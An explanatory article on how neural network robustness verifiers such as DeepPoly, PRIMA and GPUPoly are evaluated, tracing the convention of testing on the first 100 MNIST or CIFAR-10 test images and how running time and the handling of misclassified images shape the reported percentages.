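# The convention of verifying the first hundred test images in neural network robustness papers

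## What is measured when a paper verifies the first hundred test images?

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove mathematically how a network behaves on whole sets of inputs, including inputs that nobody has tried. Most of the work concerns the robustness of image classifiers, meaning that a small change to an image should not change the network's answer. A research group with a new program for such proofs usually reports how often it succeeds on a standard set of test images, and very often uses only the first 100 images in the file. The group drops the images that the network gets wrong without any change, runs the program on the rest, and reports a percentage.

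### Classifiers, perturbations and local robustness

A neural network that classifies images takes the brightness of each pixel as input and outputs one number for each class. The class with the largest output is the network's prediction. The network computes these outputs through layers of simple operations, mostly weighted sums that alternate with a function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) gives the example of a handwritten 7 with 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, which the network should classify as "7".

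Suppose each pixel of that 7 can become lighter or darker by at most 0.1, independently of the others. A pixel at 0.4 can then take any value from 0.3 to 0.5. The largest change allowed to any pixel is called the perturbation radius, written ε. A changed image x′ lies within ε of the original x when |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) illustrate the set of images within ε of x with two images, one with every pixel as dark as ε permits and one with every pixel as bright. The set contains every image whose pixel values lie between those of the two.

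Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so ε = 0.1 allows a shift of about 25 steps. For colour photographs researchers usually choose much smaller radii, often 2/255, which is two steps. Both radii allow only faint changes, but these can affect every pixel. A stray white dot on a black background falls outside both, because it changes one pixel by the full distance of 1. A radius of 1 would cover the dot, but as Albarghouthi points out, it would also include the all-black and all-white images, which no longer show a 7.

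A network has *local robustness* at a test image if it gives every image within ε of it the correct label. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) both use this definition. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) requires only that the label stay the same. The two definitions agree for an image that the network classifies correctly, but they can differ for a misclassified one. A misclassified image always fails the first definition, because the unchanged image is itself within ε, but it meets the second if the network gives the same wrong label to every image within ε.

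### What a verifier can answer

Nobody can check local robustness by trying every permitted version of an image. Singh and colleagues note that even two permitted values per pixel give 2^784 versions of a single MNIST digit, a number with 237 digits. An attack is a program that searches these versions for one the network misclassifies, usually by following the gradient of the network's error. Finding one proves that the network is not robust around that image, but a failed search does not prove that it is robust. For one digit classifier at ε = 0.4, Tjeng and colleagues found that a strong attack produced errors on 39.22% of the test images, while their exact method established errors on 48.98%, so the attack had missed counterexamples for almost a tenth of the test set.

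A *verifier* tries to check the whole set at once. It takes a network, one image with its label, and a value of ε, and analyzes the margin, which is the output for the correct class minus the largest other output. If the margin stays above zero everywhere within ε, the network is robust at that image. Kaulen and colleagues state the task as finding the smallest margin in the set. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, which means that every known method can take impractically long in the worst cases. Many verifiers therefore compute a lower bound, a value that the margin never falls below.

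Three answers are possible:

- Proved: the lower bound is above zero, so no image within ε can fool the network.
- Counterexample found: the program has produced an image within ε that the network misclassifies.
- Undecided: the program has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

ETH Zurich's *ERAN*, a widely used package of verifiers, prints these as "Verified safe", "Verified unsafe" and "Failed".

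A *complete verifier* can settle every case given enough time, typically by splitting a hard problem into smaller ones until each is easy. In practice researchers set a time limit, so a complete verifier leaves some cases unsettled, though Tjeng and colleagues point out that a longer limit will settle more of them. An *incomplete verifier* uses approximations and may fail to prove robustness even when it holds.

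Intervals give a simple example of how that happens. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a lowest and a highest possible value through each operation of the network. Albarghouthi applies interval arithmetic to a toy network that takes a number x, computes −x, and adds the two, so the output is always 0. If x lies between 0 and 1, then −x lies between −1 and 0, and adding the lower ends and the upper ends gives an output between −1 and 1. An output of −1 would require x to be 0 in one place and 1 in the other, but the interval method does not track that both numbers came from the same x. It therefore could not prove that the output stays below 0.5, even though the output is always 0.

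In a real classifier, the slack builds up from layer to layer. If the final interval is 0.3 to 0.4 for the correct class and 0.1 to 0.2 for the only other class, the correct class always has the higher output and the proof succeeds. If the interval for the correct class is 0.15 to 0.4 instead, the two intervals overlap and the proof fails. This failure doesn't show that any image in the set is misclassified, since the overlap may consist entirely of outputs that no image in the set produces.

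Better incomplete verifiers track some of the relations that intervals lose. DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in January 2019, bounds each neuron by linear expressions in earlier neurons. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) contains a small worked example in which intervals fail and DeepPoly succeeds. The bounds are usually still somewhat loose. Tjeng and colleagues compared the incomplete verifiers of their day with exact values on small networks and found that the best provable radius was less than half the true one. A network robust at ε = 0.1 might therefore be provable only up to 0.05. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that failures also become more common as the network gets deeper or ε gets larger.

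An undecided image may therefore be robust, with bounds too loose to show it, or it may have a counterexample that no attack has found. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) counts both failed proofs and three-hour timeouts as inconclusive. Benchmarks usually don't record whether each image is truly robust. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) criticise this gap in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, and build test cases whose true status is known in advance. These tests revealed numerical-tolerance problems and an implementation bug in popular verifiers, so even a "proved" result depends on the verifier being correct.

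### The two datasets and the three kinds of training

The images nearly always come from MNIST or CIFAR-10. MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. Its ten classes are six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, lists 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 test images from each class.

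Each of the two test sets comes as a single file with its images in a fixed order, so the first 100 images are the same for everyone who downloads the file. They make up 1% of the test set.

Result tables usually label the networks by training method. Standard training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the unmodified training images. Adversarial training attacks the training images as training proceeds, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD), and reduces the error on the worst perturbation the attack finds. Certified training uses an incomplete verifier to compute an upper bound on the error over all images within ε of a training image, and reduces that bound. Albarghouthi traces this approach to two methods from 2018, DiffAI and the use of IBP in training.

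Certified training thus aims at robustness that a verifier can prove. Tjeng and colleagues ran their complete verifier on two MNIST networks with the same architecture at ε = 0.1, limiting the main search to twenty minutes per image. The verifier settled every test image for the network with certified training but left 3% undecided for the one with adversarial training. However, Kaulen and colleagues write that certified training generally gives far worse accuracy on unperturbed images than conventional training does.

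### One experiment, two percentages

In an invented but typical case, a group tests a new incomplete verifier, paired with an attack, on an MNIST network. It sets ε = 0.1 and loads the first 100 test images.

First the group runs the network on the unchanged images. It classifies 97 correctly and 3 wrongly. The 97 are the *candidate images*, and the other 3 drop out. ERAN makes the same check before each analysis and prints an error message when the network misclassifies the image. Then the verifier and the attack go to work on the 97 candidates, with this outcome:

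| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified before any change | 3 |
| Proved robust | 80 |
| Counterexample found | 9 |
| Undecided | 8 |
| Total | 100 |

The group can now report either of two rates:

*verified share of candidates* = images proved robust ÷ candidate images = 80 ÷ 97 = 82.5%

*certified accuracy* = images both correctly classified and proved robust ÷ all images examined = 80 ÷ 100 = 80%

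The numerator is 80 both times, because a proof of local robustness implies that the network classifies the unchanged image correctly. Only the denominator differs. The verified share of candidates is the fraction of correctly classified images that are proved robust, and certified accuracy is the fraction of all the images that are classified correctly and proved robust. Multiplying the verified share by the network's ordinary accuracy on the same images gives the certified accuracy (0.825 × 0.97 = 0.80), so the verified share is higher unless the network makes no mistakes. ERAN reports the verified share. Kaulen and colleagues, like others who work on certified training, use certified accuracy.

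Neither rate is the share of images at which the network is robust, which Tjeng and colleagues call adversarial accuracy when it is taken over a whole test set. In the invented case, the 9 counterexamples rule out 9 candidates, which leaves 88 that might be robust. This is the *attack upper bound*, the number of candidates for which the attack found no misclassified perturbation. No sound verifier can verify more than this. The true count is between 80 and 88, which is 82.5% to 90.7% of the candidates, or 80% to 88% of all the images. For the same network, a more precise verifier could raise the 80 and a stronger attack could lower the 88.

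### Two uses for the number

Some readers want to know how robust the network is, ideally for every possible input. Verifiers for that task do not scale to networks as large as those local verifiers can handle. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* describes a common alternative, which is to "estimate" the network's overall robustness from a set of inputs. For these readers, the 80% in the example is an estimate for all 10,000 test images based on 100 of them. It is reliable only if those 100 resemble the other 9,900. Even then, it estimates the share of the full set that this verifier could prove robust, which probably understates the network's robustness because the 8 undecided images count as failures.

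Researchers who introduce a new verifier mostly want to show that it proves more than an older one. They run both on the same network, with the same images and ε, so any gap in the number of proofs comes from the verifiers and the resources each had. Singh and colleagues did this with a large MNIST network from DiffAI training. At ε = 0.3, their earlier verifier DeepZ reached 37% and DeepPoly reached 43%, which is useful evidence about DeepPoly but weak evidence of how robust the network was. At ε = 0.1, both reached 97%, so the comparison could not separate them. Comparing verifiers requires images on which one succeeds and the other fails, whereas estimating robustness requires images that are typical of the test set.

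## Where did the convention come from, and who follows it?

The percentages for DeepPoly and DeepZ cover the first 100 images in the test file, except those the network misclassified. Singh and colleagues followed this practice in the DeepPoly paper of January 2019, so that is a reasonable paper to cite for it. But each part of the practice had been used before. In 2018 researchers outside ETH Zurich were already averaging over 100 images and skipping the misclassified ones, and the ETH group had used the first 100 images in its DeepZ paper.

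### The DeepPoly experiments

For every network and perturbation radius, Singh and colleagues started with the first 100 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and kept only those the network classified correctly. They tested eight network architectures on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10, with between 610 and 88,500 hidden units, and trained some of them in several ways. On MNIST, the perturbation radius ranged from 0.005 to 0.03 for the fully connected networks and went up to 0.3 for a large convolutional one. On CIFAR-10, it never exceeded 0.012.

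Most of the results compare verifiers on the same images, and some of the gaps are wide. On a fully connected MNIST network with nine hidden layers, at ε = 0.01, DeepPoly proved 69% of the properties and DeepZ 46%. On a network with tanh activations (a smooth alternative to the ReLU), at ε = 0.015, DeepPoly proved 94% and DeepZ 1%.

However, the group also used the same images to compare networks. It trained one small convolutional architecture in three ways and concluded that the version trained with DiffAI was the most provably robust. Because this conclusion is about the networks, it depends more on whether the first 100 images are typical.

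One experiment in the paper used just one image, a handwritten 3, which was enough to show that DeepPoly could handle rotations. The group allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.001 and proved that the network still recognised the digit at every angle from −45 to 65 degrees.

Singh and colleagues gave no reason for using the first 100 images, though they credited their fully connected and convolutional architectures to three earlier papers.

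### What earlier papers did

DeepPoly's competitors in those experiments were AI2, Fast-Lin and DeepZ, all from 2018. Their developers had chosen test images in three different ways.

AI2, an earlier verifier from ETH Zurich, was tested on 10 images from each dataset. Its developers combined each image with six sizes of perturbation, which gave 60 properties per dataset for each network. Unlike the perturbations in later papers, these could only brighten pixels that were already close to full brightness. On the largest fully connected MNIST network, interval analysis proved 11 of the 60 properties, and a method that tracks some relations between neurons proved 43. With 10 images, each image accounts for ten percentage points of the result at any one perturbation size. The developers did not say how they picked the 10 images or whether they dropped misclassified ones.

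To find out which training method made a network most robust, they drew 20 images at random instead of using the fixed set from the paper's comparison of verifiers. They then measured how far along the direction of a particular attack AI2 could prove each network robust. The average distance was 0.026 for the network with ordinary training and 0.209 for the best of the three defended networks. Twenty images is a very small sample, but drawing them at random at least avoids relying on one part of the file.

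Fast-Lin came from a different group, and its evaluation already had two parts of the later convention. Its developers reported averages over 100 test images and skipped the ones that the network misclassified. But they drew the images at random, and they reported an average radius rather than the percentage of images proved robust. The radius for each image was the largest at which Fast-Lin could prove that no perturbation would make the network choose one particular wrong class. On an MNIST network with two layers of 20 neurons, the average was 0.031, while an exact method gave 0.078.

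Skipping misclassified images is natural with this measure. A misclassified image fails local robustness at every radius, so an average has to leave it out or count it as zero. With a percentage there is less reason to skip it, because it can count as a failure, as it does in certified accuracy.

The developers of CROWN, another verifier from 2018, tested it on networks that Fast-Lin's developers had already trained. They reused the same 100 random images and the same randomly chosen wrong classes, which they took from the released code. They said they did this to make the results comparable. On a four-layer MNIST network, CROWN raised the average provable radius from 0.0082 to 0.0100, an improvement of 21%. This gain cannot be due to an easier set of images, because the network and images were unchanged.

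### The first 100 images

DeepZ is the earliest of these verifiers whose developers report using the first 100 test images instead of random ones. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) took the first 100 from each dataset and defined a robustness property for each image at several radii. They gave no reason for the number or for starting at the beginning of the file. They may have taken the number from Fast-Lin, which they compared with DeepZ, or just picked a round number.

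The DeepZ paper doesn't mention dropping misclassified images, but its experiments probably did so. The DeepPoly paper, which does say that it drops them, repeats five DeepZ results on large networks with exactly the same percentages and average running times. In one of these, DeepZ proved robustness for 50% of the CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.006, in an average of 39 seconds. Networks misclassify many CIFAR-10 images, so applying the filter in only one of the papers would normally have changed that percentage. However, the DeepPoly paper may instead have copied the old numbers without applying the filter to them.

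RefineZono, which the same group published in 2019, combines fast approximate analysis with slower, more exact solvers. The paper states both steps, selecting the first 100 images and then filtering out the misclassified ones, and calls the rest "candidate images". Its main table repeats some of the DeepZ and DeepPoly results, again with identical running times. Using the same images let the group compare new results with old ones without repeating the old runs.

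The table below summarises these choices and those for PRIMA, a later verifier from ETH Zurich. All seven evaluations used both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Verifier | Year | Images from each dataset | Misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 | 2018 | 10, selection method not stated | Not stated |
| Fast-Lin | 2018 | 100 at random | Dropped |
| CROWN | 2018 | 100 at random, reused from Fast-Lin | Dropped |
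| DeepZ | 2018 | First 100 | Not stated, probably dropped |
| DeepPoly | 2019 | First 100 | Dropped |
| RefineZono | 2019 | First 100 | Dropped |
| PRIMA | 2022 | First 1,000 for most networks | Dropped |

Of the six verifiers from 2018 and 2019, only CROWN came with a stated reason for the choice of images, which was comparability. Comparability could also justify using the first 100, since anyone with the test file can find them, whereas CROWN's developers needed code from Fast-Lin to recover Fast-Lin's random images. This is a good reason to use a fixed set when comparing verifiers, but it is no reason to think that the set represents the other 9,900 images.

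### How ERAN made the slice a default

The ETH Zurich group then included the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 in the data folder of its software, ERAN. In the basic example in ERAN's documentation, the user specifies a network, a radius, a verifier and a dataset, but no images. ERAN then runs on the 100 images in the folder, checks the classification of each one before analysing it, and prints the verified share of candidates at the end. A user who follows the example therefore adopts the whole convention without making any of the three choices.

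ERAN also comes with pretrained networks. Its documentation lists 33 for each dataset, 66 in total, including networks with standard, adversarial and DiffAI training. They range from 110 to about 967,000 units. The package includes DeepZ, DeepPoly and RefineZono, and ETH Zurich asks researchers comparing their work with AI2 to use ERAN as the baseline.

Using the first hundred test images saves a lot of work for a group with a new verifier. The group can download the networks, the images and several competing verifiers together, and check its installation against published percentages. To use other images, it would have to prepare them and run every competitor again, because the published percentages would no longer apply. That is probably a large part of why the convention lasted, although the documentation doesn't explain why the folder holds these images.

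### Longer slices

The ETH group itself later moved beyond 100 images. In 2021 it published GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly that runs on graphics processors and handles much larger networks. In 2022 it published PRIMA, which gains precision by analysing several neurons jointly. The group's table of PRIMA results covers the first 1,000 images for nine networks, six on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, even though the slowest network took more than six minutes per image.

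Reporting also changed, from only a percentage for each verifier in the older ERAN tables to counts in the PRIMA table. For one six-layer MNIST network at ε = 0.026, the PRIMA table lists 960 correctly classified images, an upper bound of 842 on the number that could be proved robust, and 510 that PRIMA proved robust. Readers can calculate either the verified share of candidates or certified accuracy from these counts. Under the common label "first 1000", the number of candidates varies widely, from 980 for one of the MNIST networks to 289 for one of the CIFAR-10 networks.

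For two other CIFAR-10 networks in the table, the group instead used 100 random images from the evaluation of Beta-CROWN, a competing verifier, much as CROWN's developers had reused Fast-Lin's images. ERAN has an option for selecting such a set, so it is not limited to images at the start of the file. But its documentation still describes the bundled images as the first 100 of each test set, even though most of the PRIMA results on the same page come from 1,000 images.

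## Why do papers verify so few images?

Verifying one image can take minutes on a large network, which could explain why researchers stop at 100. Singh and colleagues gave no reason for their choice in the DeepPoly paper, so this is an inference, but it fits the running times they published. On ConvSuper, an MNIST network with 88,500 hidden units, DeepPoly averaged 400 seconds per image on a 14-core processor. At that speed, 100 images take about 11 hours, and the full test set of 10,000 takes about 46 days.

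### What the running times add up to

The table extends some published average times per image to 100 and 10,000 images, assuming that one machine handles the images one after another and that the network classifies them all correctly. The DeepPoly and DeepZ times come from Singh and colleagues. The PRIMA time comes from the documentation for the *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)*, from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab.

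| Verifier and network | Average per image | 100 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly, MNIST ConvSuper, ε = 0.1 | 400 s | 11 hours | 46 days |
| DeepZ, MNIST ConvSuper, ε = 0.1 | 133 s | 3.7 hours | 15 days |
| DeepPoly, CIFAR-10 ConvBig, ε = 0.006 | 322 s | 8.9 hours | 37 days |
| DeepPoly, MNIST ConvBig, ε = 0.1 | 50 s | 1.4 hours | 5.8 days |
| PRIMA, MNIST 9x200, ε = 0.015 | 394.6 s | 11 hours | 46 days |

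The 9x200 network has only 1,610 units, about one fiftieth as many as ConvSuper. PRIMA takes as long on it as DeepPoly takes on ConvSuper because PRIMA does much more computation per neuron to get tighter bounds.

A paper also repeats these runs for several networks, radii and verifiers. The DeepPoly paper's results on large networks cover six combinations of network and radius, each with DeepZ and DeepPoly. The twelve average times per image add up to about 1,500 seconds, so 100 images would take 42 hours and 10,000 would take almost six months. The real totals are lower because the group skipped misclassified images. PRIMA's results on the first 1,000 images for nine networks took about two weeks of computing, and the full test sets would have taken about twenty weeks.

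But running time is a much weaker explanation for why the DeepPoly paper verified so few images on its small networks. On two MNIST networks with 3,010 units each, DeepPoly averaged at most 15 seconds per image, so 1,000 images would have taken about four hours. Singh and colleagues used the same 100 images for these networks as for ConvSuper. Perhaps they chose a number that was practical for the slowest networks and used it for all of them.

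### Why one image can take minutes

DeepPoly spends most of its time on a step called back-substitution. To approximate a ReLU well, it needs the lowest and highest values that the ReLU's input can take. That input is a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer. DeepPoly replaces each of those neurons with its linear bound in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only pixels remain. Plugging in the neurons' intervals instead would give loose bounds, because it misses terms that cancel during substitution. In the toy network that adds x and −x, substitution gives x − x = 0, whereas intervals gave a range from −1 to 1.

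For a whole layer, each step backwards multiplies two matrices, which takes on the order of N³ operations if every layer has N neurons. A layer deep in the network needs many such steps, and DeepPoly starts again from each layer in turn. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) gives the total for n layers as O(n²·N³). Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the work by about four, and doubling the width multiplies it by about eight. Interval arithmetic needs only O(n·N²), according to the poster for the same work by Serre, Müller and colleagues. For six layers of 500 neurons, the two expressions differ by a factor of 3,000. Convolutional layers need fewer operations than the formula gives if the program takes into account that each neuron depends on only a small window of the previous layer.

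Complete verifiers are limited instead by the number of cases they may have to check. A ReLU is *stable* at an image if its input stays positive, or stays negative, for every permitted perturbation. It then acts as a linear function or as a constant zero, so the verifier can treat it exactly without extra computation. If the input can have either sign, the ReLU is unstable and the verifier may have to consider both cases separately. With k unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2^k combinations. The verifier splits on one ReLU at a time and drops a branch once the bounds on that branch are tight enough to decide it, so it usually examines only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

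The number of branches a verifier needs varies enormously between images. Tjeng and colleagues counted them for an adversarially trained MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. The median image needed no branching, but one image in a hundred needed more than 20,000 branches, and the worst needed 50,360. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a standard splitting method on a CIFAR-10 network, with a median of 52 branches and a mean of 63,474. The median running time was 3.9 seconds and the mean 40.7, so a few hard images accounted for most of the computing.

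A time limit keeps the verifier from running for days on one image, but an image it can't resolve still uses up the whole limit. On a small network with 500 ReLUs, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues reached its 20-minute limit on 16% of the test images. It proved nothing about those images, which took up over 60% of the total running time.

The perturbation radius matters too, because a larger radius makes more ReLUs unstable. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, a complete verifier took about two hours per 100 images on a small convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.1 it took almost 28 hours on the first 100 test images. (The images at the smaller radius were different ones, in sets that each contained a single digit.)

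This is awkward for anyone comparing verifiers, because the radii at which two verifiers' results differ are usually ones where many proofs are difficult, and complete verifiers take a long time to run at those radii.

### Early evaluations on all 10,000 images

Verifying a full test set was already feasible for some networks around the time the DeepPoly paper appeared. Tjeng and colleagues reported doing so in 2019, in a revised version of their 2017 preprint. They used a complete verifier, which one would expect to be slower, on a modest machine with 8 CPUs and 8 GB of memory. For two of their MNIST networks, verifying all 10,000 images took about 10 hours, roughly as long as training each network on a single GPU.

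However, those were the two fastest MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, averaging 3.5 and 3.7 seconds per image. Tjeng and colleagues also tested networks that averaged 136 and 312 seconds, or 16 and 36 days for 10,000 images on the same machine. The total for all eleven combinations of network and radius in their main results is about 76 days. They point out that several machines can verify different images at the same time, which shortens the wait but not the total computing time.

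The speed of the fast networks had little to do with their size. One of the two had exactly the same architecture as the network that averaged 136 seconds, and differed only in its training:

| MNIST network, ε = 0.1 | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs per image | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
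| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Fully connected, a different certified training | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

Certified training is the main reason for the gap between the first two rows. One way to tighten the bounds it uses is to make more ReLUs stable, meaning that they don't switch within ε. Standard and adversarial training don't use such bounds, so neither directly rewards stable ReLUs.

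The network in the last row is an exception to the rule that certified training makes networks quick to verify. Its training used a different kind of bound, based on semidefinite programming, and left about 60% of the ReLUs unstable. Tjeng and colleagues noticed that many of the weights were close to zero. When they set most of the weights to zero, the average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the error on unchanged images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. So the time needed to verify 10,000 images can vary greatly even between networks that are about equally accurate.

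### GPUPoly's speed-up

GPUPoly, the version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, reduced the running time much further. Müller and colleagues compared the two on a normally trained ConvSuper at ε = 8/255. The median time per image was 271 seconds for DeepPoly on a 14-core processor and 266 milliseconds for GPUPoly on an Nvidia V100, a factor of about 1,000. Running times on normally trained networks cluster around the median, so the median can be used to make a fair estimate of the total. For the 9,901 MNIST test images that ConvSuper classifies correctly, DeepPoly would need 31 days and GPUPoly about 44 minutes.

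Much of GPUPoly's speed comes from parallel hardware, but it also avoids unnecessary work. It starts with a quick interval analysis, which shows that some ReLUs are stable. GPUPoly skips back-substitution for those, since it wouldn't improve their treatment. The original DeepPoly did the full back-substitution for every ReLU. That helps explain why it needed 400 seconds per image on the 2019 paper's ConvSuper network, even though that network was trained with DiffAI, a certified training method, and was relatively easy to verify.

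On a network with mostly stable ReLUs, there is very little left to do. For a CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 neurons and DiffAI training, the median fell from 309 seconds to 4.5 milliseconds, a factor of 68,000. The effect of training is just as striking within GPUPoly's own results. On ResNet18, a residual network with 558,000 neurons, the median was 397 seconds after adversarial training and 17 milliseconds after DiffAI training, even though the second network faced a radius almost 16 times as large. (For networks with certified training the median understates the total, because the few images on which the shortcut fails take far longer.)

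Müller and colleagues used all 10,000 test images for their ten fully connected and convolutional networks, but only the first 1,000 for the six residual ones. They don't explain the difference, but a shared set of images has to be small enough for the slowest run. The adversarially trained ResNet18 classified 823 of the 1,000 images correctly. At the median time per image, verifying those takes almost four days, and the full test set would have taken more than five weeks. GPUPoly was much faster on the residual networks trained with DiffAI, but the competing verifier in the same comparison had median times of up to a minute on them.

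### Where cost still matters, and where it does not

Complete verifiers can take many hours to check even 100 images. The mini-batch paper, from October 2025, ran the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on the first 100 test images for five networks, which took between 4 and 32 hours per network. Verifying one network with just 500 ReLUs took almost 12 hours. The paper's own method, which verifies similar images together, reduced the longest run from 32 hours to 12, but at that rate 10,000 images would still take about 50 days.

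Time limits in 2026 papers also allow long runs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses 100 problems per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds each, so a single method could need up to 28 hours per network. The limit in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) is 150 seconds for methods that split cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) shows no result from any competing tool for some images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes.

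Researchers can also spend the same computing time on more networks instead of more images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed. They ran a leading complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, on the first 100 test images at several radii, with a limit of five minutes per image. Their results for three radii cover 3,000 runs, which could have taken up to 250 hours. Using all 10,000 test images would have raised that maximum to almost three years.

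At ε = 0.007, Le and Cao proved the networks robust on an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks. Verifying more images on a single network would not have revealed this spread, so verifying 100 images on each of ten networks was a sensible use of the time. Le and Cao say the computation required kept the number of networks small, but they don't say whether it also determined the number of images.

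Fast incomplete verifiers mostly no longer need to be limited to a small subset of the test images. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) includes GPUPoly results on the full test set for every image network in the paper. On an Nvidia A10, GPUPoly averaged about 0.1 seconds per image for MNIST and 0.2 seconds for CIFAR-10, so each test set took roughly half an hour or less.

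DeepPoly can now run much faster, even on an ordinary processor. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a system that works out in advance which computations a given architecture requires and reuses this plan for every image. On the configurations that both systems completed, Scepter ran DeepPoly 87 times faster than ERAN on average. If that ratio held for ConvSuper, verifying 10,000 images would take about 13 hours instead of 46 days.

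Large evaluations are already normal in research on certified training, even with complete verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues report certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test split and cite five earlier papers that do the same. They used 24 processor cores and one Nvidia H100 for each experiment. An evaluation this large is feasible partly because certified training makes networks easier to verify, and they need one because they want to measure how robust the networks are.

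Some evaluations use few images even when the runs are short. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a verifier for perturbations that change only a few pixels, but by any amount. On several small MNIST networks, it averaged under a second per image when three pixels could change, yet the evaluation still used 100 images. With five pixels, the average on one of those networks rose to 18 seconds. As in the DeepPoly paper, the harder settings may have limited the number of images used for the easy ones, but habit would explain the number equally well.

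### Reasons other than cost

Authors rarely explain why they chose a particular number of images. One exception is *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026), which uses only 10 images per network for a "comprehensive yet tractable evaluation". Each image leads to as many as 75,000 separate proof attempts, so even 10 images can make for a large evaluation.

Another stated reason is comparability with earlier work. CROWN's developers gave this reason for reusing Fast-Lin's 100 random images. Le and Cao likewise say they based their verification setup on the 2025 VNN-COMP competition. They took the five-minute limit from its results, which showed that α,β-CROWN solved few additional problems after that point. They say they used test images to avoid images the networks had seen in training, but that doesn't explain why they took the first 100.

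Repeating an earlier setup also lets researchers copy published results instead of running old verifiers again. Tjeng and colleagues compared their verifier with several others on small MNIST networks from the Fast-Lin paper, and said they took the other verifiers' running times from that paper. It is an inference that they did this to save work. They had no times for one competitor, Reluplex, under two of the three ways of measuring perturbations, because the Fast-Lin paper didn't include them. Copied running times depend partly on the old hardware, but copied proof counts remain valid on a new machine if no time limit affected them.

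Convenience probably matters as well, since ERAN comes with these images. No author cited here gives convenience as a reason for using 100 images, so this is also an inference.

Finally, 100 images may be enough for the comparison a group wants to make. When DeepPoly proves 94% of the properties and DeepZ 1%, another 9,900 images would hardly change the conclusion. Tjeng and colleagues used all 10,000 test images to measure how robust networks were, but only 100 to compare their exact results with the bounds from incomplete verifiers. That fits this explanation, although they don't offer it.

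## What happens to images the network misclassifies?

Two groups that both use the first 100 test images may still verify different images. A network usually misclassifies some of the 100 before any perturbation. Researchers can drop those images, count them as failures, or test only whether the network's wrong answer stays the same under perturbation. On MNIST, the choice usually changes the result by a few percentage points at most. On CIFAR-10, it can change the result from 25% to 86%, and it can change which of two networks looks more robust.

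### Dropping them and keeping them

Most papers from the ETH Zurich group, including the GPUPoly paper by Müller and colleagues, drop misclassified images before verification. ETH Zurich's ERAN likewise reports the share of correctly classified images that it verified.

A percentage of correctly classified images is hard to interpret without knowing how many there were. ERAN's documentation lists 40% for DeepPoly on a CIFAR-10 network called ConvBig at ε = 0.008, but doesn't give the number of images the network classified correctly. The 40% would mean 20 proofs if the network got 50 of the first 100 images right, and 32 if it got 80 right. The tables for GPUPoly and PRIMA list the counts.

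Other groups include misclassified images in the denominator. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) presents SDP-FO, a verifier that gets tight bounds from a computationally intensive kind of convex optimization. Its results are percentages of all 500 test images examined, and the table also shows each network's accuracy on unchanged images and under attack. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which presents the algorithm behind α,β-CROWN, likewise reports percentages of all 1,000 or all 200 images. Some of those results are for the same networks and the same 1,000 images as PRIMA's, so dividing PRIMA's counts by 1,000 makes them comparable.

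A paper can also use the first 100 images without removing the misclassified ones. *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the first 100 MNIST images and reports every result out of 100. It separately reports that its three networks classified 99, 98 and 99 of the images correctly.

### One result as three percentages

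ERAN's table of PRIMA results includes a residual network for CIFAR-10, listed as "ResNet [Wong]" after the author of its certified training method. At ε = 8/255, PRIMA proved it robust at 249 of the first 1,000 test images. What percentage that makes depends on which images count:

| Images in the denominator | Number | Share proved |
|---|---|---|
| All images examined | 1,000 | 24.9% |
| Candidate images | 289 | 86.2% |
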